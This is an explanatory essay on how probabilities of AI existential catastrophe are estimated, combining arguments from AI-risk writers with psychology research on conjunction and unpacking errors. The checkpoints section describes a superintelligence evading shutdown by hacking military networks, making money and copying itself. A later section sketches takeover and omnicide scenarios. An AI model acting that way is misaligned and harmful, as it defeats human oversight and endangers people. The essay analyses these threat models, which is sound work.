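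A required premise can also have several supports, each sufficient alone. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for an AI able to do science and engineering to quickly outperform people. If that is right, doubts about one advantage hardly affect the premise. They also have no bearing on whether such a system would want to harm anyone.

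### Every step as a chance to intervene

Many skeptics see a long chain of events as a series of opportunities to break it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this reasoning as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Skeptics who argue this way accept that people might one day be able to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human thinking in nearly every field, and that its goals might conflict with human values. But they argue that people could decline to build it. People could also keep control of the energy and computer chips it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, and shut it down if it became threatening. On this view, disaster happens only if humanity misses every one of these opportunities.

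The reconstruction draws on public statements by several critics. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then switch off the computers. He has since called AI an existential risk, mostly because of misuse. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it depended on people for chips and power.

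Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. Such a system would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could make money in financial markets, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023.

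The objection to the later checkpoints is strongest if the first dangerous system is already far beyond human ability, and weaker if it is only somewhat better than people and still needs factories that people run. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI systems will far surpass human ability, and we can't settle that by defining superintelligence.

Being able to stop a disaster also doesn't mean humanity is likely to. Suppose there are five checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about 3% of the time. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody with power takes the danger seriously, and that every checkpoint then fails. Even if each checkpoint still has a 50% chance of failing overall, the chance that all five fail is now about 30%. Five checkpoints that depend on the same officials noticing the same warning give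 little more protection than one. A skeptic has a much better case if the checkpoints fail for different reasons, as a treaty and a technical tool for detecting hostile plans probably would.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use the same structure to argue for taking the risk seriously. They describe four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable systems with the goal of destroying it. Disaster requires all four to fail, so the chain rule gives its probability, as it did for Carlsmith's six premises.

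The results for several imaginary readers vary widely. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
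| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can keep the risk at or below 5% only if alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working when neither plateau happens. They also hope to shift the burden of proof onto critics who call stories of destruction speculative, because a critic who expects humanity to survive must be relying on a story of survival that may be speculative too.

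That demand is fair, but it doesn't give a starting probability. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the case against alignment never shows that powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with people. Countries, for instance, have conflicting goals but usually don't destroy one another. The three philosophers reply that countries deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, while humanity might be unable to deter a much stronger AI.

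The time span also matters. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the survival stories must hold for a few thousand years. A constant risk of one in a thousand per year leaves only a 5% chance of surviving for 3,000 years. This makes permanent oversight look nearly hopeless, as Cappelen and colleagues argue, but only if the yearly risk never falls close to zero. They expect new AI abilities to overcome old safeguards from time to time. A reader who expects defences to become steadily more reliable will estimate a much higher chance of survival from the same four stories.

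Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers a reader who has no idea how likely each of the four stories is and so gives each one 50%, which makes the risk 6.25%. Grossi points out that people would probably use well-aligned AI to oversee other AI, and that this form of oversight is gone once alignment has failed. If half of the reader's 50% for oversight depends on aligned AI, the chance of successful oversight falls to 25% and the risk rises to 9.4%. If the reader instead removes a third for oversight that depends on aligned AI and another third for oversight that works by banning the research, the risk rises to 10.4%.

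The same reader could also lower the risk from 6.25% to 3.1% by adding a fifth story, "some other way to survive", at 50%. If that story contains four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Putting 50% on every story is therefore no more neutral than it was for Bentham's Bulldog's five steps. Grossi also describes a connection that the four stories leave out. An attempt to ban AI research might fail after years in which funding for research had dried up. Powerful AI would then arrive when the methods for controlling it were outdated, making oversight less likely to succeed.

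The two methods err in opposite directions when their lists are incomplete. Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, notes that forgetting a way to survive leads to overestimating the risk, while forgetting a way to be destroyed leads to underestimating it. He gives the example of a world with many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which each keeps the others from taking over, so humanity survives even though nobody has aligned or disabled them. Dung therefore treats the survival method as an upper bound on the risk and the traditional method as a lower bound. A reader who agreed with both Carlsmith and the alignment fan could put the risk between about 5% and 21.6%, although the two calculations don't define disaster in quite the same way. Both bounds depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. If the lower bound comes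 out above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong, so doing both calculations is a useful check.

In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison assumes that people can tell when a list is nearly complete, an assumption psychologists have tested.

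### Disasters that don't follow one chain

Some writers try to make the list of routes complete by definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every way AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first that matches, so none is counted twice.

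Each category has its own story. In the one where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland because machines are better customers than people, and most humans starve. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Small violations set off larger ones until the war kills almost everyone. In another story, a robotics company secretly makes a vaccine for its own staff, then releases a deadly virus during a conflict with governments.

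These stories serve their purpose, which is to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and having five categories instead of two doesn't make the disaster more likely, just as sorting possible asteroid impacts by continent doesn't make an impact more likely. Four of the five stories also depend on cheap, capable robots or drones, so a reader who expects robotics to progress slowly should consider all four less likely.

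Blocking one route to disaster can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some dangers but worsen others, especially the concentration of power. Tight restrictions might cut the chance of mass murder by a small group from 10% to 2% while raising the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 10% to 18%. If the two can't both happen, the total chance of disaster from these routes stays at 20%. A forecaster who lowers the probability of the first because of the restrictions must also raise the probability of the second.

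In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are sudden events such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. An accumulative risk fits neither a chain of steps nor a list of routes that are each sufficient for disaster. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake content has made public debate nearly impossible and criminals control networks of hacked household devices that can attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to repair.

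Correlation between causes can raise the risk here. Suppose a society can survive any two of five such harms but not three, and each has a 20% chance of becoming severe. If they are independent, the chance of three or more is about 6%. If severe harms always come together, it is 20%. If any one of the five were enough for disaster, the same correlation would lower the risk from 67% to 20%. A reader therefore has to know whether disaster requires one failure or several before judging whether shared causes raise or lower the risk.

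Accumulative risk also weakens the checkpoints argument. Kate Vredenburgh, another critic of the survival stories, observed that when danger builds slowly, no single development raises it enough to justify drastic action. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics, and add that a ban in one region would achieve little if others kept going. But they think that, in principle, being cautious would still require a ban at some point, partly because each year of development makes AI harder to remove. They also think their four stories can cover slow disasters, since the model covers such a long period. But a plateau would then prevent disaster only if it came well before superintelligence, while AI was still too weak to cause even gradual collapse.

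### How lists change people's estimates

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes, and estimated how often each kind of problem would be responsible when a car failed to start. One group's tree had six named kinds of problem and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Another group's tree omitted the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so its "other" branch should have included those problems too. The first group's estimates for those three branches and "other" add up to about 47%, but the second group gave "other" only 14%. Professional mechanics also gave too little weight to what was missing.

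This counts against the party comparison. Most drivers know that ignition systems fail, yet they barely noticed when the diagram left out ignition failures. Anyone working from four survival stories or one path to disaster could easily miss omissions too, and AI has no repair records to check against. Adding an "other" category helps only a little, because people tend to assign it too little probability.

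Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A description's support comes from the evidence it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Unpacking A into particular cases usually brings more evidence to mind and raises A's judged probability, while unpacking B lowers it.

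In one of their experiments, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the causes separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, totaling 73%. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar pattern for diagnoses. About 80 participants read three case descriptions and judged the probability of each diagnosis on either a short list with an "other" option or a longer list that divided "other" into particular diseases. Their probabilities should have added up to 100% but exceeded it for all three cases, and by more with the longer list.

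Part of the reason may be that people avoid extreme numbers. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models a person who imagines a limited number of cases and then adjusts the result towards the middle of the scale. With 18 imagined cases and a mild adjustment, someone facing a true probability P would on average answer 0.9P + 0.05. If there were ten routes to disaster that can't happen together, each with a true probability of 1%, this person would on average put the overall risk of disaster at 14%, not far from the correct 10%. But they would put each route at 5.9%, and the ten answers would add up to 59%. The same habit would lower the result for a chain of required steps. Ten steps that are each 99% certain have a 90% chance of all succeeding, but the person's answers would multiply to only 54%. This habit could therefore produce both the multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse.

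According to support theory, listing ways AI could destroy humanity should make disaster seem more likely, and listing survival stories should make survival seem more likely. Cappelen and colleagues use four survival stories to argue that the risk is substantial, but they give several reasons to doubt each one. A reader who saw only the stories' headings might well become more optimistic.

Unpacking can also backfire. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that its effect depends on which examples people see. They compared estimates for death from disease with estimates for the same event described as death from particular diseases "or any other disease". Listing typical causes, such as heart disease and cancer, did not raise the estimates much. Listing less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, lowered them, although both descriptions covered every disease. People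 seem to think of typical examples when they hear the general term, and an odd list draws their attention to weaker ones. Illustrating AI catastrophe with its strangest versions may therefore make it seem less likely than giving no examples.

Giving readers a small number for each route can have a similar effect. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told participants that a flea bite had a 58% chance of causing an infection. Some participants also saw the 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, at roughly 7% to 10% each, and they judged infection less likely than the others did. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that most people had answered sensibly, while a minority who gave very low answers produced much of the difference.

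They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven small numbers, getting about 8%, instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% showed no effect, while those who didn't showed a large one. Ingendahl and colleagues caution that people may have made up their explanations afterwards to justify a low answer. Even so, the same ten routes to AI catastrophe could plausibly mislead two readers in opposite ways. A reader who estimates each route herself may end up with a total that is far too high, while one who reads ten small percentages in somebody else's table may think the total risk is about as small as one of them.

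## How people judge the probability of several steps together

Averaging probabilities underestimates the risk of disaster when any one of several unlikely routes is enough, and overestimates it when every step is required, because the probabilities of the steps should then be multiplied. For more than fifty years, psychologists have found that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening in roughly this way. In other experiments that seem to show the reverse, people who know that one event tends to lead to another often think the connection is weaker once they learn about a step in between.

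The first result suggests that readers would find a long argument for AI catastrophe too convincing, and the second suggests that they would not find it convincing enough. Which result applies depends on what readers already believe and what question they are trying to answer.

### Overrated conjunctions

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. In one pairing, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people bet on the seven draws, even though the chance of seven reds is 48% (0.9 to the seventh power) and the chance of red on the single draw is 50%.

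They made the opposite choice when the series was a disjunction. Most people preferred the 50% draw to seven tries at getting at least one red marble from a bag that was only 10% red, even though the seven tries had a 52% chance of success. In both cases they seemed to start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

The two mistakes are the same. Losing the second series means drawing white seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% white, which has the same 48% chance as drawing seven reds did in the first. People who avoid that gamble overestimate the chance of seven whites, just as they overestimated the chance of seven reds.

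The tendency to overestimate the probability of several things all happening doesn't favour either side in the dispute about AI. Carlsmith's premises must all hold for his argument to end in disaster, so a reader with this bias will overestimate the probability of disaster. Soares lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, so the same reader will overestimate the probability of survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's moderate optimist gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of failing, which makes the risk that all four fail 6.25%. Someone who averaged the four probabilities instead of multiplying them would put that risk at 50%.

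Tversky and Kahneman made the error more obvious in 1983. Their most famous question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

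Critics complained that the description of Linda invites the wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting questions are harder to dismiss on those grounds. At an international forecasting congress in July 1982, they questioned 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

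The two groups' answers contradicted each other, because any year with both events is a year with a suspension. No individual analyst was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Analysts who saw the shorter version probably found it hard to think of a reason for a suspension, while the longer version gave the invasion as a reason. A vivid cause may also make an outcome easier to picture. Something similar could happen with AI. A person might give human extinction a 1% chance when asked about it in general, but 3% when asked about extinction through a particular sequence of events.

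### Two-step estimates by physicians

Unlike Linda's politics, most steps in an AI argument make the next step possible. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin studied such sequences in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (2022). A real case prompted their research, in which doctors had counselled a patient in a way that fitted the conjunction fallacy and a child died of injuries suffered during a prolonged labour.

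They surveyed 215 physicians in three groups. The first group of obstetricians read about a baby whose brow was coming first. To be born vaginally, the baby had to turn to a deliverable position and then come out safely. A group of lung specialists read about a patient with a small growth on the lung and estimated the chance that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which required the growth to be cancerous and the biopsy to detect it. Both groups estimated the chance of the overall outcome first, then the chance of each step.

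Physicians estimated the probability of the second step given that the first had happened. By the chain rule, the product of a physician's two answers should therefore equal their overall estimate, whether or not the steps are independent. Arkes and colleagues compared each physician's overall estimate with the product of that physician's own answers, so a mistaken medical belief could not by itself create a mismatch.

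| Group | Physicians | Share committing the conjunction fallacy | Average overall estimate, compared with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetricians, overall outcome first | 67 | 74.6% | 12.8 points too high |
| Lung specialists, overall outcome first | 84 | 86.9% | 19.8 points too high |
| Obstetricians, separate steps first | 64 | 70.3% | 18.0 points too high |

Across the three groups, 78.1% of the 215 physicians gave incoherent answers. Arkes and colleagues counted an answer as incoherent if the physician rated the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its steps, while giving the other step less than a 100% chance. This test misses some large errors. A physician who gave each step 70% and the sequence 69% would pass, although the product of the two steps' probabilities is 49%. Only one physician gave the sequence a probability exactly equal to the product.

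Arkes and colleagues used the third group to test a possible remedy. They expected obstetricians to do better if they had to think about the separate steps first. The share committing the fallacy was a little lower than in the first group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the average overestimate was larger. Many of these physicians had given round numbers such as 30% or 40%, which are easy to multiply. Arkes and colleagues concluded that the physicians either didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't recognise that they needed it. Physicians with more years of practice did no better.

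The obstetric results call for some caution because a baby lying brow first can sometimes turn and come out face first, and the questions about the separate steps covered only one position that allows vaginal birth. An obstetrician thinking of both positions could reasonably give vaginal birth a higher chance than the product of those steps' probabilities, just as the traveller who missed a connection could still take a coach. The lung specialists' scenario leaves much less room for a second route, since a biopsy rarely shows cancer that isn't there, yet their overestimates were the largest of all.

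The physicians also worked quickly, typically finishing the survey in two or three minutes, whereas a careful skeptic may spend days on an argument about AI. Extra time would help someone who knows to multiply the steps' probabilities but rushed, though perhaps not someone who never thinks of multiplying.

### Averaging the steps

One explanation for these errors is that people take a kind of average. The configural weighted average model assumes that they give more weight to the smaller of two probabilities:

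estimate = β × smaller probability + (1 − β) × larger probability,

where β is between 0.5 and 1. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used a β of 0.8, which had fitted earlier data well. If one step has a 40% chance and the other 65%, the model predicts an estimate of 45% (80% of 40, plus 20% of 65). The product is 26%. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two numbers, so a person who estimates this way will constantly commit the conjunction fallacy. But they will still be fairly good at ranking conjunctions, because the less likely step has the most influence.

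Nilsson and colleagues tested the model on 29 students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course. The students watched marbles come out of five boxes with different proportions of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates for two boxes were on average 18 percentage points too high. A second round of watching taught them more about the boxes, and they ranked the pairs more accurately, but they were no better at combining the chances, and their estimates were still 17 points too high.

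In a second experiment, 20 of 41 students could see their own estimates for the single boxes on the screen while judging the pairs. This reduced the average overestimate from 20 points to 8. By the final round, 8 of the 20 students with this aid committed the fallacy in fewer than a tenth of their answers, but 6 committed it in more than nine-tenths. Those 6 were very consistent from one round to the next. Seeing the numbers apparently helped students who multiplied to do so correctly and those who averaged to do so more reliably.

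A reader who averaged Carlsmith's six credences, whatever the weights, would get at least 40%, which is eight times Carlsmith's own 5%. If the reader applied the formula repeatedly, combining the running estimate with each new premise, the order of the premises would affect the result, and a likely premise could raise it. The estimate would be about 42% after five premises. The sixth, at 95%, would raise it to about 53%, even though another requirement can only lower the true probability or leave it unchanged. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, an author could make a weak argument look better by adding steps that nobody disputes.

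Averaging can't be the whole explanation. About 12% of the physicians rated the two-step sequence as more likely than either of its steps, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged. Arkes and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which physicians judged whether patients would have particular pairs of symptoms, and around half of their answers, or more, followed this pattern.

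People's tendency to avoid extreme numbers may also contribute, and random noise in their estimates could have the same effect. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, found a pattern that fits. They showed 162 people a jar with 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones and asked how likely different results of drawing three balls were. The true probabilities ranged from 0.1% for three yellows to 73% for three blues, and on average people overestimated every result except three blues. If people judge AI arguments the same way, they will overestimate a very improbable chain of steps far more than one whose steps are all nearly certain.

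Nilsson and colleagues' Basel results are also hard to explain by noise alone. If conjunction errors were random slips, the people with the most erratic estimates should make the most errors, but some of the most consistent students had the highest error rates. Different people probably use different methods, so a model that describes the group may be wrong about any one reader.

### Events that happen only once

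An AI catastrophe would be a single event with no past cases to count, unlike drawing marbles in known proportions or diagnosing patients after seeing many others. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about real possibilities of this kind, including a Greek exit from the European Union and the discovery of intelligent aliens. For each pair of events, they estimated the chance of each and the chance of both.

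The average estimate was 15% for the United States adopting an open-border policy, 46% for English becoming its official language, and 26% for both together. Khemlani and colleagues concluded that people often split the difference between two probabilities. They propose that people do this with an intuitive system that represents the strength of a belief as a rough magnitude, a little like a length on a line. Such a system can find a point between two lengths much more easily than it can multiply them.

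The participants' three estimates were inconsistent in 56% of cases, meaning that they implied a negative probability for some combination of the events. Khemlani and colleagues' measure counts estimates for both events together that are too low, as well as those that are too high. For example, if someone gives A a 70% chance, B 75% and both together 40%, the chance that neither happens would be minus 5%.

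People did somewhat better when they estimated the single events first, giving inconsistent answers in 51% of cases, compared with 62% when they estimated the conjunction first. Arkes and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from thinking about the parts. Participants came close to the product of their two estimates in 28% of cases, but multiplying didn't guarantee a correct answer. Khemlani and colleagues had chosen events that affected each other's chances, so the second factor should have been a conditional probability, which participants had not estimated.

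Asking for conditional probabilities doesn't remove the problem, because people make mistakes with those too. The follow-up experiments in *Naive probability* (2015) found violations of probability theory in estimates of conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities. A format like Carlsmith's makes the multiplication reliable, but not the estimates that go into it.

Khemlani and colleagues also tried a version in which 18 people answered partly in words, on a seven-point scale from "impossible" to "certain". Inconsistencies fell from 68% with numbers to 34% with words. Some of this drop comes from the coarser scale, which hides small contradictions. People who discuss AI in phrases like "fairly unlikely" may therefore sound more consistent than they would if they gave percentages.

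### When a middle step weakens belief

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume wrote that people feel more convinced by an immediate inference than by a long chain of arguments, "however infallible the connexion of each link may be esteem'd". He held that a belief is an especially lively idea, and that it loses some of that liveliness at each transition from one idea to the next.

Hume was describing a loss of conviction, which multiplying probabilities doesn't explain. If every link were infallible, the product would be 100% however long the chain was. He put the remark in a chapter on kinds of probability that philosophers don't accept as reasonable grounds for belief.

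Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, found a related effect in seven experiments. Participants saw data on how often a cause and an effect occurred together. Some then learned that later research had found the cause to act directly, while others learned that it acted through a middle step. Both groups had the same data, but those who heard about the middle step gave the effect a lower probability.

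To see why this is a mistake, suppose a drug relieves pain in 70 of every 100 patients. Researchers later discover that it works by blocking an enzyme, which it does in 84 of the 100, and 70 of those 84 feel better. The discovery doesn't change the 70% success rate. A patient who now lowers that estimate because the drug might not block the enzyme is counting some failures twice, since the 30 patients without relief already include the 16 in whom the enzyme wasn't blocked.

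Stephan and colleagues found that people who learn more about how something works come to think it works less well, a result they call "the paradox of knowing more". They think people confuse discovering a step that was always there with adding a new one, as when an extra relay makes a machine more likely to break. Only an added step is a reason to lower the estimate.

Bes, Sloman and colleagues (*Non-Bayesian Inference*, 2012) had already found that people give higher probability estimates for direct connections than for indirect ones. They told 180 students in Toulouse about sets of three related variables, such as magnesium level, sleep quality and muscle tone. In 40% of cases all three were high, in 40% all three were low, and in the rest they were mixed. The students also saw a diagram of how the variables affected one another, then estimated how likely one variable was to be high in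 a person when another was high.

In some diagrams the two variables were next to each other and the third came at the end of the chain, while in others the third lay between them. Students gave higher estimates when the two variables were directly connected. They read about three variables either way, so the difference wasn't simply due to the longer chain giving them more to take in. It was modest, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and much the same in another experiment where 120 students saw the cases one at a time. It made no clear difference whether those students saw 5 cases or 60, which suggests that they relied more on the diagram than on the data.

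These lower estimates may be partly reasonable, however. If the mixed cases are evenly divided, Bes and colleagues' data imply an 87% chance that one variable is high when another is, whether the two are neighbours or the ends of the chain. But if each link had that strength and the first variable affected the last only through the middle one, the figure for the ends would be about 77%. The data therefore don't quite fit the diagram of an indirect chain, and a student who trusted the diagram more had a reason to give the indirect connection a lower number. The experiments by Stephan and colleagues are better evidence of an error, because their data directly covered the relation between cause and effect.

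In the first experiment by Bes and colleagues, which compared chains with other causal arrangements, about 40% of the 144 students gave similar estimates whichever arrangement the diagram showed.

### Chains that cross causal islands

A person can accept every link in a chain and still deny that its first event causes its last. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands?*, showed this in five experiments with everyday events. Participants readily agreed that exercising makes a person drink water, because it makes them thirsty. They were much less willing to say that sex makes a person nauseous, although they agreed that sex can cause pregnancy and that pregnancy can cause nausea.

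Johnson and Ahn think people store their knowledge of causes in separate clusters, or causal islands. Exercise, thirst and drinking belong to one cluster. Sex and pregnancy belong to one cluster and pregnancy and nausea to another, so people don't automatically connect sex with nausea. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) gives the example of a man who drinks a glass of wine, falls asleep and has a dream. People thought the wine caused the sleep and the sleep caused the dream, but not that the wine caused the dream. The links in such chains were as strong as those in chains where people did think the first event caused the last, so weak links can't explain the difference.

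Their chapter describes a similar inconsistency in an experiment by Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner. People were asked how variables such as air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affected each other in a closed room containing a pan of water. They often said that one variable would change a second and the second would change a third, but that the first would not change the third.

Arguments for AI catastrophe draw on several subjects that people usually think about separately. Carlsmith's premises move from machine learning to business incentives, then to accidents, political control and finally the value of the future. A reader might know a lot about two of these subjects but have no familiar story that connects them all. Such a reader could find each step plausible and still feel that the conclusion has little to do with the beginning. That feeling would come from how people organise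 knowledge, so it would be weak evidence about whether the conclusion follows.

Hume tried to explain why people don't doubt that Julius Caesar existed, even though a long chain of copies separates them from the original evidence. He argued that the links are all of the same kind, each depending on the honesty of printers and copyists, so the mind passes over them easily. A chain weakens belief more when its links differ and each needs separate thought.

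The islands research has two limits when applied to AI. Johnson and Ahn asked whether one event caused another, not how probable the second was given the first. A person may deny that wine caused a dream but agree that it made the dream more likely. People also seem to handle unfamiliar chains differently. Johnson and Ahn point to an experiment in which participants who learned two new links combined them correctly. With no familiar story to rely on, people may turn to rules or statistics. A newcomer to AI risk might therefore connect the steps more easily than a specialist whose knowledge is divided into separate subjects.

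### Which result applies to an argument about AI

Averaging could produce both of the main results. Suppose experience shows that a cause leads to its effect 80% of the time. A person then learns of a middle step and mistakes it for an additional requirement with a 60% chance of being met. Multiplying would give 48%, while the weighted average, with β at 0.8, gives 64%. That is too high for two separate requirements but too low for the original relation, which still holds 80% of the time. This is only a possible explanation, since the two lines of research measured different errors, but it shows that they don't contradict each other.

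The form of the question can also change how likely people think the same events are. Johnson and Ahn describe a study in which people judged explanations for a traffic accident. People who considered the driver's nearsightedness and a severe storm together thought the combination more likely than either alone, because poor eyesight and poor visibility make a convincing story. But people who had already accepted nearsightedness as the explanation thought a storm less likely, because they no longer needed a storm to explain the accident. The study involves two contributing causes, not a sequence, so it is only a partial guide to multi-step arguments.

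The research on conjunctions is the closer match for a reader who goes through Carlsmith's premises without calculating and then gives an overall credence. Like the physicians, this reader judges a whole sequence without a known success rate for it. The likely mistake is to give an overall credence higher than the product of the reader's own estimates for the steps. Applying this result to AI is an inference, because the experiments covered other subjects and mostly used two events, while Carlsmith has six premises. A reader who distrusts the subject might also give a low overall credence without considering the steps.

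The weakening effect matters more for people who had an overall probability in mind before they saw the steps. Someone might start at 10% because of the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, then read a six-step scenario, notice how many things have to happen, and drop to 2%. If the researchers were already thinking of roughly those steps, their estimates accounted for the chance that each would fail. Dropping to 2% then counts the steps twice, which is the same mistake the patient made in worrying about the enzyme.

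But 10% from a survey is much weaker evidence than 70 recoveries in 100 patients. Nobody has observed how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and the researchers may never have thought about some of the steps. A reader who finds a good reason to doubt one of the steps can reasonably lower the total, but the number of steps alone isn't a good reason. A reader can also give this particular scenario a 2% chance and still put the overall risk at 10%, if other routes to catastrophe account for the rest.

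Many newcomers have no idea how software could kill anyone, and for them a middle step can make the conclusion more believable. Johnson and Ahn illustrate this with a medical trial in which duct tape removed 85% of warts, compared with 60% for freezing. They expect people to doubt the result until told that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response against the virus. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* supports that expectation with experiments in which adding a mechanism raised people's ratings of causal claims, and raised their ratings of explanations even more.

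A person who could think of no way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and then learns of a plausible one, can reasonably raise their credence. But they would commit the conjunction fallacy if they gave the detailed scenario a higher probability than the general claim that AI will cause a catastrophe somehow. Bes and colleagues cite a study by Crisp and Feeney in which people committed this fallacy more strongly when one part of the conjunction seemed a stronger cause of the other. Each of Carlsmith's steps helps to explain the next, so his argument may lead people into this error more than a list of unrelated predictions would.

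A fairly simple experiment could test how much of this carries over to arguments about AI catastrophe. Researchers could record what people already believe, then give some of them a bare claim about AI catastrophe and others the same claim with its steps. Each reader would also estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. If the question covered only that path, an overall probability higher than the product of a reader's estimates would suggest that the reader had overestimated the chance of all the steps happening together. If people's credence in the general claim fell after they read steps they mostly found likely, that would look more like the weakening effect, especially among those who began with a firm estimate.

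## Ease of reading, vivid scenarios and belief

An argument can become more or less believable without any change to its steps. Most people encounter Carlsmith's premises in a long report with percentages attached. Other writers have turned similar premises into a story with dates, characters and an ending, which is easier to read and to picture. Psychologists have studied how this kind of ease affects belief since the 1970s. Some of the effects are well supported, others are smaller than commonly believed, and in a few cases ease reduces belief.

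### Fluency, familiarity, vividness and coherence

Fluency is how easily a person can read, imagine or understand something. People can mistake it for a sign of truth because they notice the ease without noticing its cause. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) describes causes unrelated to a claim's content, such as strong contrast between text and background, neat handwriting, a clear recording or a familiar accent.

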